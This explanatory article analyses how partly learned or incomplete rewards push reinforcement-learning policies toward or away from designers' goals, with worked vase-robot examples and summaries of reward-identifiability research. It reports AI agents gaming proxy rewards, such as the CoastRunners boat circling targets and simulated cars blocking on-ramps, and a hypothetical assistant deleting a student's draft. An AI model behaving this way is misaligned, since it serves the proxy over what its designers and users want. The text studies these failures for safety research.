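# Policy bias when an AI system's reward has been only partly learned

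## True goals, learned rewards and the direction in which a policy leans

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward for the results of its actions. Over many trials, the agent shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most useful work has no score, so designers have to create a reward by writing a formula by hand or fitting a model to people's ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. Either method usually captures only part of what they want. An agent trained on such a reward may still serve the designers' goal quite well, or training may push it steadily away from that goal. *Policy bias* is a working term, not a standard one, for whether training pushes the agent towards or away from the goal, and how strongly.

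An agent can earn a high reward while failing at the intended goal. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. OpenAI also noted that imperfect proxies like this one often work well, so knowing that a reward is flawed is not enough to predict which way the agent will lean.

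### Policies, rewards and returns

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. A policy therefore determines how the agent behaves even in situations that never came up in training.

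The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) write the return of a policy π under a reward R as J(π, R), with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A policy has a return only under a particular reward.

The *true reward* is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the designers intend. Usually nobody has written it down. The *learned reward* is an estimate of the true reward from data, and a *proxy reward* is any stand-in for the true reward, learned or handwritten. A policy's true return and learned return are its total true reward and total learned reward. A policy's *regret* is the true return of the best possible policy minus its own true return.

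Leike and colleagues call their version of reward learning *reward modelling*. People give feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns from that feedback while the agent trains on the model's output. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so researchers can check each for errors. Learning what to achieve is the weak point. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that rewards never appear directly in any kind of data. Every method therefore has to assume something about how people's choices follow from what they want, and nobody should expect to get this assumption, called the *behavioural model*, exactly right.

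### How a learned reward comes to be incomplete

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced a fictional office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. The learned reward behind such a robot can fall short in three ways.

A learned reward can omit something that matters. If a cleaning robot's reward counts dirt but has no term for vases, breaking a vase does not lower the reward, and even the smallest gain in cleaning speed justifies breaking one. Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly indifferent to everything it leaves out.

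The data can also fail to determine the reward. Suppose people compare pairs of cleaning runs and, in every pair, the run that removed more dirt also broke fewer vases. A reward equal to the dirt removed predicts their choices perfectly, and so does one that also subtracts ten points per broken vase. Even if the model has an input for broken vases, it can't learn the right weight for it from these comparisons, and more of the same sort wouldn't help. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

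Finally, a learned reward can be right wherever people gave feedback and wrong somewhere new. For example, a reward model might correctly penalise broken pottery in every training office but miss broken glass vases in a showroom because its camera input does not register them. Machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like the ones they trained on. Leike and colleagues consider this problem more severe for the reward model than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is intact. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true and a spurious component, and gives a constructed two-point example in which the reward looks predictive in training but optimising it lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs. The example proves that this can happen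 but does not show how often it does.

The three overlap, because a question the data left open tends to go unnoticed until a new situation exposes it. They are still worth distinguishing, since feedback from the showroom would fix the problem with the glass vases but would not help a reward that has no vase term. A policy can also go wrong in new situations when the reward is correct, by competently pursuing a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training (goal misgeneralisation).

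### Four ways to clean an office

Let J stand for true return. Then

policy bias = (J(policy) − J(reference)) / (J(best) − J(reference)).

The *reference policy* is the standard of comparison, such as a random policy, an untrained network, or an ordinary person's way of doing the job. A value of 1 means the policy is as good as the best one, 0 means it is as good as the reference, and a negative value means it is worse than the reference. The value also equals 1 minus the ratio of the policy's regret to the reference's regret. Multiplying the true reward by a positive constant, or shifting every return by the same amount, does not change the value.

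Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is the units of dirt it removes minus 10 for each vase it breaks, while its learned reward counts only the dirt. The robot has four available policies, and the wandering one is the reference.

| Policy | Dirt removed | Vases broken (average) | Learned return | True return | Regret | Policy bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
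| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Brisk | 9 | 0.2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Reckless | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 | −0.14 |

Training that maximises learned return ends at the reckless policy, which is worse than wandering about. But the same faulty reward correctly ranks the careful policy far above the wandering one. If the robot's motors were too slow for reckless cleaning, training would stop at the brisk policy and lose only a seventh of the possible gain. The sign of the bias therefore depends on both the reward and the available policies. It can also depend on a number that nobody wrote down, such as the true penalty per vase. If that penalty were 8 instead of 10, the reckless policy would return 2, against 1.2 for wandering, and its bias would be slightly positive. The bias changes sign at a penalty of about 8.9.

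### Choosing the reference

Changing the reference policy shifts the zero point and rescales the scores, but never changes the order of the policies. Against a robot that stays switched off, which has a true return of 0, the reckless policy scores exactly 0, or neutral. Against a clumsy machine that removes 3 units of dirt and breaks half a vase (a true return of −2), it scores +0.2. Against the brisk policy it scores −7, because the brisk policy is so close to the best that the denominator shrinks to 1. Doing nothing is not a neutral choice of reference either. In discussing penalties on side effects, Amodei and colleagues noted that suddenly stopping may be far from passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

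Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long used the same kind of ratio, called the human-normalised score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) defines it as the agent's score minus a random policy's score, divided by the size of the gap between a human expert's score and the random policy's. A negative value means the agent did worse than random. *ANO* (2026) applies the ratio to simulated robots, replacing the human expert with TD3, another learning algorithm. Since neither a human nor TD3 is the best possible player, these scores can exceed 1. They also depend on a reward that everybody can see, which is missing when the reward has to be learned. The choice of reference has caused problems for just as long. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tried dividing scores by the size of a random agent's score. In Freeway the random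 agent scores almost nothing, so scores of 10 to 20 became thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent got above 1.

The sign of policy bias is close to an existing definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy has a lower true return than a base policy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, which excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this threshold and describes it as less strict than the test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). In the 2022 paper's example, a robot has three rooms to clean and a simplified proxy for their value, and the proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two sets of rooms. The vase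 robot's learned reward fails that test as soon as it puts brisk above careful, whereas only reckless fails the base-policy test. The ratio also measures how far a policy falls short of the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues published enough true returns to calculate the ratio in four simulated environments. Each return is the median over five training runs. The calculation uses the policy they trained directly on the true reward in place of the best policy.

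| Environment | Reference | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Policy bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | −41 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −1.8 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | −18 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | −1.3 |

In the traffic case, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter commuting time for everyone. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway flowing freely but left drivers stuck on the ramps. The value of −41 is partly an effect of scale, since the reference, a standard model of human driving, was already close to the best policy. In the gridworld, one policy trained on the proxy with a restraint pulling it towards the reference reached 9.17, above the "best" policy's 8.54, so "best" in practice means the best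 that anyone has found. The four negative values out of four don't show how common negative bias is, because three of these environments came from earlier work that had presented them as examples of reward hacking.

### Other things that go by the name of bias

Statisticians use "bias" to mean consistent error, as opposed to scatter. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply that distinction to language models. They split a model's error into squared bias (a steady pull towards the same wrong result) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally sampling each question at least 30 times, and found that the longer these 2025 models reasoned or acted, the more of their error was variance. Policy bias is an average over runs, so a single smashed vase can't establish it. The average also hides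 scatter. A robot that cleans carefully on half its runs and returns −8 on the other half has the same true return and policy bias as the reckless robot, but for different reasons.

Hägele and colleagues divide the bias into two parts, the behaviour's average departure from the training objective and the training objective's departure from the intended one. An incomplete learned reward produces the second part. They believed that their own tasks contained no meaningful amount of it, so their finding should not reassure anyone about badly specified rewards. Where the objective is poor, they worry that this part would dominate the error as models improve and the rest shrinks.

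Incompetence also needs a separate check. The wandering robot does badly because it hardly cleans. Leike and colleagues call this sort of failure the reward-result gap, a mismatch between the reward model and the reward that the agent appears to be optimising, and they trace it to sparse rewards, poor exploration or stalled training. The policy-bias figure does not distinguish this failure from misdirection, but learned return does. The wandering policy collects a learned return of 2 and the reckless one 10. A policy with a high learned return and a low true return is competent but misdirected.

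The remaining uses of "bias" refer to possible causes of the lean. A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Human irrationality is a bias in the teacher. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies people who overvalue the near future or hold wrong beliefs about how their actions affect the world, and derives a bound on the expected error in the inferred reward that grows linearly with the size of the bias. But an error in the reward doesn't always change the policy. If the learned reward overvalued every unit of dirt by 50% but left the vase term unchanged, the careful policy would still score highest, with 12 against 11.5 for brisk and 5 for reckless.

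*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses "bias" for a persistent error in the learning signal. In its experiment, an agent trained first on the true objective in Hopper, a standard simulated control task, and then on a reward with a fixed error added. True return declined while the policy kept updating without numerical breakdown, so stable training is poor evidence that a policy leans toward the true goal. A reward-learning *process* can also be biased, when the agent's behaviour affects which reward the process arrives at.

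### Incomplete contracts

Economists studied the problem of partly specified goals long before machine learning researchers did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would state the pay for every action in every possible circumstance, but real contracts never do, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Each reason has a counterpart in reward design, where the unverifiable term becomes a learning problem that no known technique solves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

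That explains why learned rewards are incomplete, but not which way the policy will lean. For that, they borrow a result from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. When a worker has several tasks and only some are measurable, stronger incentives for the measurable ones can draw effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better with weaker incentives. This is an argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores. Similarly, a garage that pays its mechanics per completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The vase robot fits the pattern because it breaks a vase to collect its last two units of dirt. But the argument applies only when the tasks compete. In an office where the fastest route happened to avoid the vases, the same learned reward would lead to a good policy.

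Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask why a human mover, paid per box under a contract that never mentions vases, walks around the vase anyway. They answer that law and custom add implied terms to the contract, so a mover who breaks the vase expects to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed. They conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms outside the reward function, though they admit that such external penalties seem difficult to apply to a machine. Their paper offers an argument and a research programme, but no experiment to support the conjecture. It also gives a reason to doubt a fixed figure of 10 per vase, because the right penalty depends on the circumstances. The vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but breaking it may be the worst thing the mover could do if those patients hold it sacred.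 A fixed penalty in a learned reward is at best an average over the offices that supplied the data.

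## What the data leave undetermined about a reward

So far the vase robot's true reward has subtracted exactly 10 for a broken vase. Suppose instead that the designers don't know the penalty, w, and try to learn it by showing people pairs of cleaning runs and asking which run was better. If no vase broke in any of those runs, w was always multiplied by zero. This is a case of partial identifiability, since a learned reward with w = 0 predicts the answers exactly as well as one with w = 1,000. Runs with broken vases would not help either if the people watching could not see the vases.

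The value of w decides which policy is best, and also which way the reckless policy leans.

| Penalty w | Wandering | Careful | Brisk | Reckless | Policy bias of reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 | 5 | −10 | −1.25 |

That bias changes sign at a penalty of about 8.9, so data that fit every w do not determine even its direction. The same uncertainty matters much less for the careful policy, which breaks nothing and has a bias between 0.75 and 1 for any penalty of zero or more.

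*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of this problem. A data source is represented as a function f that turns a reward into data, and a use of the reward as another function g, such as the one that turns a reward into its best policy. All the rewards that produce the same data form a class, and no amount of data from that source can pick out one member. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the class gives the same result under g, that is, if f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R). In the vase example, f returns people's ranking of runs without breakages, and g returns the best policy in an office full of vases. Penalties of 0 and 10 for breaking a vase produce the same ranking but different best policies. A cleverer algorithm can't tell the two penalties apart, because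 it would receive the same data under both. The designers need another source of data or an extra assumption.

Suppose they watch a skilled cleaner who could work in any of the four ways and always chooses the careful one. If the cleaner always does what is best by the true reward, then 8 must be at least 9 − 0.2w, so the penalty w is at least 5. This narrows the class of rewards, but penalties of 5 and 20 are both still possible, and the sign of the reckless policy's bias is still undetermined. Even the lower limit of 5 depends on the cleaner's competence, because someone who had never noticed the faster routes would behave the same way with a penalty of 1.

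### Potential shaping

Some ambiguity survives even when a demonstrator behaves perfectly in every situation. Take any function Φ, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. If an action a moves the agent from state s to state s′, and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less, define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called *potential shaping*. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with the proof that it never alters which policies are optimal. The proof needs only the sum of the added terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

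[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each positive term cancels against a negative term one step later, and the last term goes to zero because γ is below 1. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy does not affect which state that is. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which changes neither the ranking of policies nor their policy bias.

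For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 5 and every other room has a potential of 0. A robot that walks into the kitchen receives an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it walks out at the next step, it loses 5, which is worth 4.5 after one step of discounting. If it stays, it loses 0.5 per step forever, and those discounted losses also add up to 4.5. No route through the office gains anything from this extra reward, although anyone reading it would conclude that the designers like to have a robot in the kitchen.

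### What choices reveal

People do not always take the best option, so many methods assume that they take better options more often. Under the common model of *soft-optimal* choice, the probability of an action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / (sum of exp Q(s, b) over all available actions b),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Taking logarithms gives

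log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Choices thus show only how much actions differ in value, not their common level. A cleaner who takes the careful route 73 percent of the time and the brisk one 27 percent has log odds of 1, so the careful route is worth one unit more. The two routes could be worth 8 and 7, or 108 and 107. Potential shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from every action's Q in a state. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that gives each action's probability by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

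Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this model separately. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' dynamic discrete choice and the entropy-based form of *inverse reinforcement learning* (inferring a reward from behaviour) make the same predictions once both are put on the same scale. Kang also restates a converse from both fields, that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour only if they differ by a shaping term. So if the dynamics, the discount and the amount of noise are known, and every choice probability is observed, the shaping term is the only part of the reward left undetermined.

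Economists usually remove this remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, and the model's specification supplied its cost. The rest of the reward then follows from the choice probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that this step is unnecessary for comparing policies, because the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities can stand in for the reward. This substitution shifts every policy's value by the same constant, so the differences between policies stay correct. The method also covers some changes to the situation, such as predicting how much the person would gain or lose if one option were removed.

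### The same reward in a different building

That guarantee holds only if the dynamics and the discount stay the same. Consider a robot in a corridor with an endless supply of dirt, where each step of cleaning earns a true reward of 1. A door leads to an already clean kitchen, and if the robot goes in, it stays there and earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, the return is 10 for cleaning forever and 0 for going through the door.

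Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by the kitchen potential above, so that pushing the door gives 4.5 and each step in the kitchen gives −0.5. The learned returns are again 10 for cleaning and 0 for going through the door, so training on this reward produces the ideal policy. But if the designers install the robot in a building where the door is locked, each push gives 4.5 and the robot never reaches the kitchen, where the negative rewards would cancel the gain. Pushing at every step then has a learned return of 45, against 10 for cleaning, but a true return of 0. Measured against a reference robot that cleans or pushes at random (a true return of 5), the policy bias of the robot that maximises the learned reward is 1 in the first building and −1 in the second.

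The learned reward went wrong because it attached the 4.5 to the push instead of to the arrival in the kitchen. If it had scored the arrival and given a push that ends in the corridor the value from the shaping formula, the robot would have cleaned in both buildings. Shaping in that full form preserves the best policy under any dynamics. But no push in the training building ended in the corridor. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward can take any value on transitions that cannot happen, so behaviour in the training building doesn't show how to score a push at a locked door.

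Changing the discount does similar damage, even in the original corridor. If the designers reuse the learned reward there but train with a discount of 0.5, perhaps because a shorter horizon speeds up training, the added terms no longer cancel. The robot gets a reward of 4.5 at once for going through the door and loses only 0.5 in total afterwards, for a learned return of 4, compared with 2 for cleaning. It therefore walks into the kitchen and does nothing. In this example, the same happens at any discount below 0.7.

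Whether an inferred reward is good enough also depends on what it is for. Skalse (2025) observes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system built to imitate someone doesn't need the person's real preferences, as long as the inferred ones help it imitate. A system meant to find out what the person wants does need them. The kitchen reward would be fine for imitation but misleading about what the person wants.

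For explaining behaviour in one setting, the economists' anchor is, as Kang says, a normalisation rather than a restriction, since any pattern of choices remains possible under it. But van der Laan and colleagues warn that once the dynamics change, the rewards that fit the old behaviour generally differ on which policy is better and by how much. Choosing an anchor then means choosing one of those rewards. For example, an analyst might set the reward for standing still to zero when people actually dislike a robot that blocks the corridor. That error may do harm in a new building even though it did none in the old one.

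Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn from demonstrations how to separate reward from potential. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, a classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and its score has one part for the reward and another for the potential. Kang finds that this separation is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states connect in the right way, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any one of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns, and few offices meet all four.

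### Wants and competence

The discussion so far has assumed that the behavioural model is correct. When it is wrong, more data can make the designers confident in the wrong reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An algorithm that explains such behaviour as a strong preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A helpful assistant could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

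Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the obvious remedy, inferring people's biases along with their wants, can't work from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward paired with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, at least one planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Even knowing exactly what someone would do in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

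The cleaner who walks around the vases may plan well and dislike breakages. The cleaner may instead have no wants and simply follow a fixed routine, or may want dirt and broken vases and reliably choose the worst way to get them. All three explanations predict every step the cleaner takes. An observer can reduce the ambiguity from shaping by watching the same person in buildings with different layouts, but this ambiguity need not shrink with more settings.

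The potential loss is large. For any reward R and its reverse, −R, a policy's regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, so the policy loses at least half of that gap under one of them. If an agent considers both rewards possible, no policy can guarantee it a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards. It limits what anyone can guarantee without assumptions, but does not predict how much a typical method will lose.

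Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule out the cleaner who longs for broken vases, even though that story seems needlessly complicated. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The fixed-routine explanation takes only a few more symbols than the policy, so it is close to the minimum. A sensible account of the person's biases is longer because it has to contain more information. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner turns the sensible explanation into the perverse one, which is therefore almost exactly as long.

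This part of the argument is less secure than the part about fitting behaviour. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the sensible explanation as a single digit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and call their results semi-formal. Still, the minus signs add little length in any language that people would use.

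### Assuming that people are fairly competent

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing information has to come from "normative assumptions", which no observation of behaviour can supply. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility proof and ask how little a designer needs to assume. Assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks is not enough, because a person who always minimises −R would behave exactly like one who always maximises R. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the designer already knows the true reward in some of the tasks.

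They tested both with simulated demonstrators in random mazes on a 14-by-14 grid with seven rewarding or punishing squares. The 12 demonstrators included an optimal one and others that were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks, each with and without random noise. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations. They then inferred the rewards, planned optimally for them, and measured the share of the maximum true reward that the resulting policy collected. This share equals the policy bias measured against a reference that collects no reward.

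| How the method models the demonstrator | Average share of maximum true reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumes a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in where the learning began, and almost all of the value depends on that starting point. When the researchers moved the walls and had each method predict the optimal demonstrator's next action, the method without the optimal start was right 72.4 percent of the time, against 63.6 percent for the version that began with a competent planner. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor check on a learned reward, since the more accurate method had learned almost nothing useful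 about what the behaviour was for, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

The table also shows how much a wrong assumption about the demonstrator can matter. Treating a noisy but otherwise rational demonstrator as optimal yielded 8.5 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 90.7 percent under the correct assumption. But replacing an exact planner with a more flexible one learned from known rewards also lowered the share, from 98.1 to 86.9 percent with an optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues considered this loss larger than the benefit of learning the biases. All of the demonstrators were simulated and most were close to competent, which favours the assumption of near-optimality. People who are systematically bad at a task would be a harder test of that assumption.

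### How wrong the behavioural model can be

Since no model of human behaviour will be perfect, it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* contains proofs of a positive and a negative result. The negative result covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible true demonstrator who behaves almost exactly like the model in every state, yet leads the designers to a reward whose parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible. The researchers constructed this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of only the actions that appear in the data, which no ordinary human bias would do.

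The optimistic proof supposes that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more attractive again. Then

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, in the states that the person actually visits, and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. The linear bound on the error from short-sightedness or false beliefs follows from this result. The researchers admit that the smoothness condition fails even in a simple navigation problem.

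The experiments tested whether the error in the learned reward stays small when people have plausible biases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person moved past lava and a less valuable stopping point towards a goal of unknown value, with a 30 percent chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated the slipping or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft game, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilot either misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly. In all of these experiments, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the learned reward.

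The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten together, treated it as the true human, and tested a series of models that mixed it with a near-optimal pilot. Models that contained more of the human policy inferred the landing pad's location more accurately. This is encouraging, but each model in the series was a direct step closer to the human policy, whereas psychologists who improve a model of real people may correct one bias and leave another in place. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, and the theory assumes that the true reward is identifiable, which removes the ambiguity described earlier in this section.

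*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) seeks necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard behavioural model to tolerate a given kind of error, so that researchers know how much of the error they must remove. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the question to rewards that are only approximately right. It characterises exactly how far behaviour may depart from the model before the error in the reward passes a chosen threshold, and finds that very mild departures can produce very large errors.

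The two lines of work conflict less than they seem to, because two rewards can be close in their numbers or in how they rank policies. Suppose one person values an object at 0.01 and another at −0.01. Under soft-optimal choice, the first takes it 50.25 percent of the time and the second 49.75 percent, so a modelling error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. Their rewards differ by only 0.02, which is consistent with a tight bound on parameter error, but an agent that maximises one reward does the opposite of what the other calls for. Requiring rewards to have larger numbers wouldn't exclude such cases, since a big shaping term can make both rewards larger without changing anyone's behaviour.

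Little is at stake if the person is almost indifferent. But the same choices can come from weak preferences or from strong ones expressed noisily, and van der Laan and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, fix the noise level by convention. For example, the cleaner who takes the careful route 73 percent of the time can be treated as making a single decision between true returns of 8 for the careful route and 9 − 0.2w for the reckless one, where w is the penalty. With the noise at its conventional level, log odds of 1 imply a difference of 1 between the returns, so the penalty is 10 and the policy bias for reckless cleaning is −0.14. If the cleaner is twice as sensitive to differences in value, the same choices imply a difference of only 0.5, so the penalty is 7.5 and the bias is +0.19. The designers could decide between the two by watching the same cleaner choose between routes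 that differ only in how much dirt they remove.

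## Rewards that omit what matters or reward the means instead of the end

A learned reward may have no term for broken vases, which is a different problem from knowing that vases matter but being unsure how heavily to penalise breaking one. It may also reward something that people want only because it leads to something else, such as a full bucket of water. Researchers have built a formal model of each error, and the models help predict when training a robot on such a reward is worse than leaving it switched off.

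### A world with more attributes than the reward

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the state of the world by L attributes, numbers that people want to be as high as possible. The true utility rises with every attribute. The designers give the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. A cost function also rises with every attribute, and the robot can only reach states whose cost is within a fixed budget, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy utility approaches the highest value that the budget allows.

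In one illustration, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a loss. These results are calculated from a model, not measured on a real platform.

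The first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free part of the budget without reducing the proxy. The robot could then raise the proxy by spending that part on an attribute the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

This result doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off, because the gain in the counted attributes might outweigh everything the robot gave up.

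### Happiness and beauty

A philosophical re-examination of the model by Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a world with only two attributes, such as happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and both attributes have a floor of 0. The budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each further unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness.

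Suppose the world starts with 3 of each. This uses 16 of the 20 units in the budget, so the robot can first raise happiness with the remaining 4 without reducing anything else. After that, it has to give up beauty to raise happiness further. The table shows one such path. To calculate policy bias, we treat the true utility of a state as the true return of the policy that leads there, and compare it with the true utility of leaving the world alone. The last column gives the policy bias for a world that starts with 2 of each.

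| Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Policy bias, starting at (3, 3) | Policy bias, starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | −1.29 | 0.44 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | −2.72 | 0.09 |
| 4.29 | −1 | 3.29 | −4.22 | −0.27 |
| 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 | −18.1 | −3.66 |

The robot stops in the fourth row when the floor is 0. Stopping there is a clear loss for the world that started at (3, 3) and a small gain for the one that started at (2, 2), although the reward, the budget and the final state are the same in both cases.

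The last two rows apply if beauty can fall lower. Reducing beauty from 0 to −10 adds only 0.07 to happiness, but the robot does it because the proxy still rises. Happiness stays below 4.33 whatever happens to beauty, so true utility ends up below 4.33 plus the minimum value of beauty. If that minimum is low enough, true utility falls below any given level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this. It concerns the set of states that fit the budget and have a true utility of at least u, ignoring the floors. Here, *compact* roughly means that going far enough in any direction always leads out of the set. If the set is compact for every u, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy ends at or below that level. If the set is not compact for some u, this does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

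Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure both by an attribute's *sensitivity*, the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. At (3, 3), happiness and beauty have the same sensitivity. Once beauty reaches 0, a little extra budget would add 19 times as much true utility if spent on beauty rather than happiness, but the robot still spends it on happiness.

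In Neth's example without compactness, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. The robot trades each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so it reaches the best possible state wherever the floors are. But if the proxy counted only x, the robot would trade away y instead, and it would lose more true utility the lower the floor of y. So without compactness, omission can still be harmful, depending on what the designers choose to count.

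### Conditions for harm

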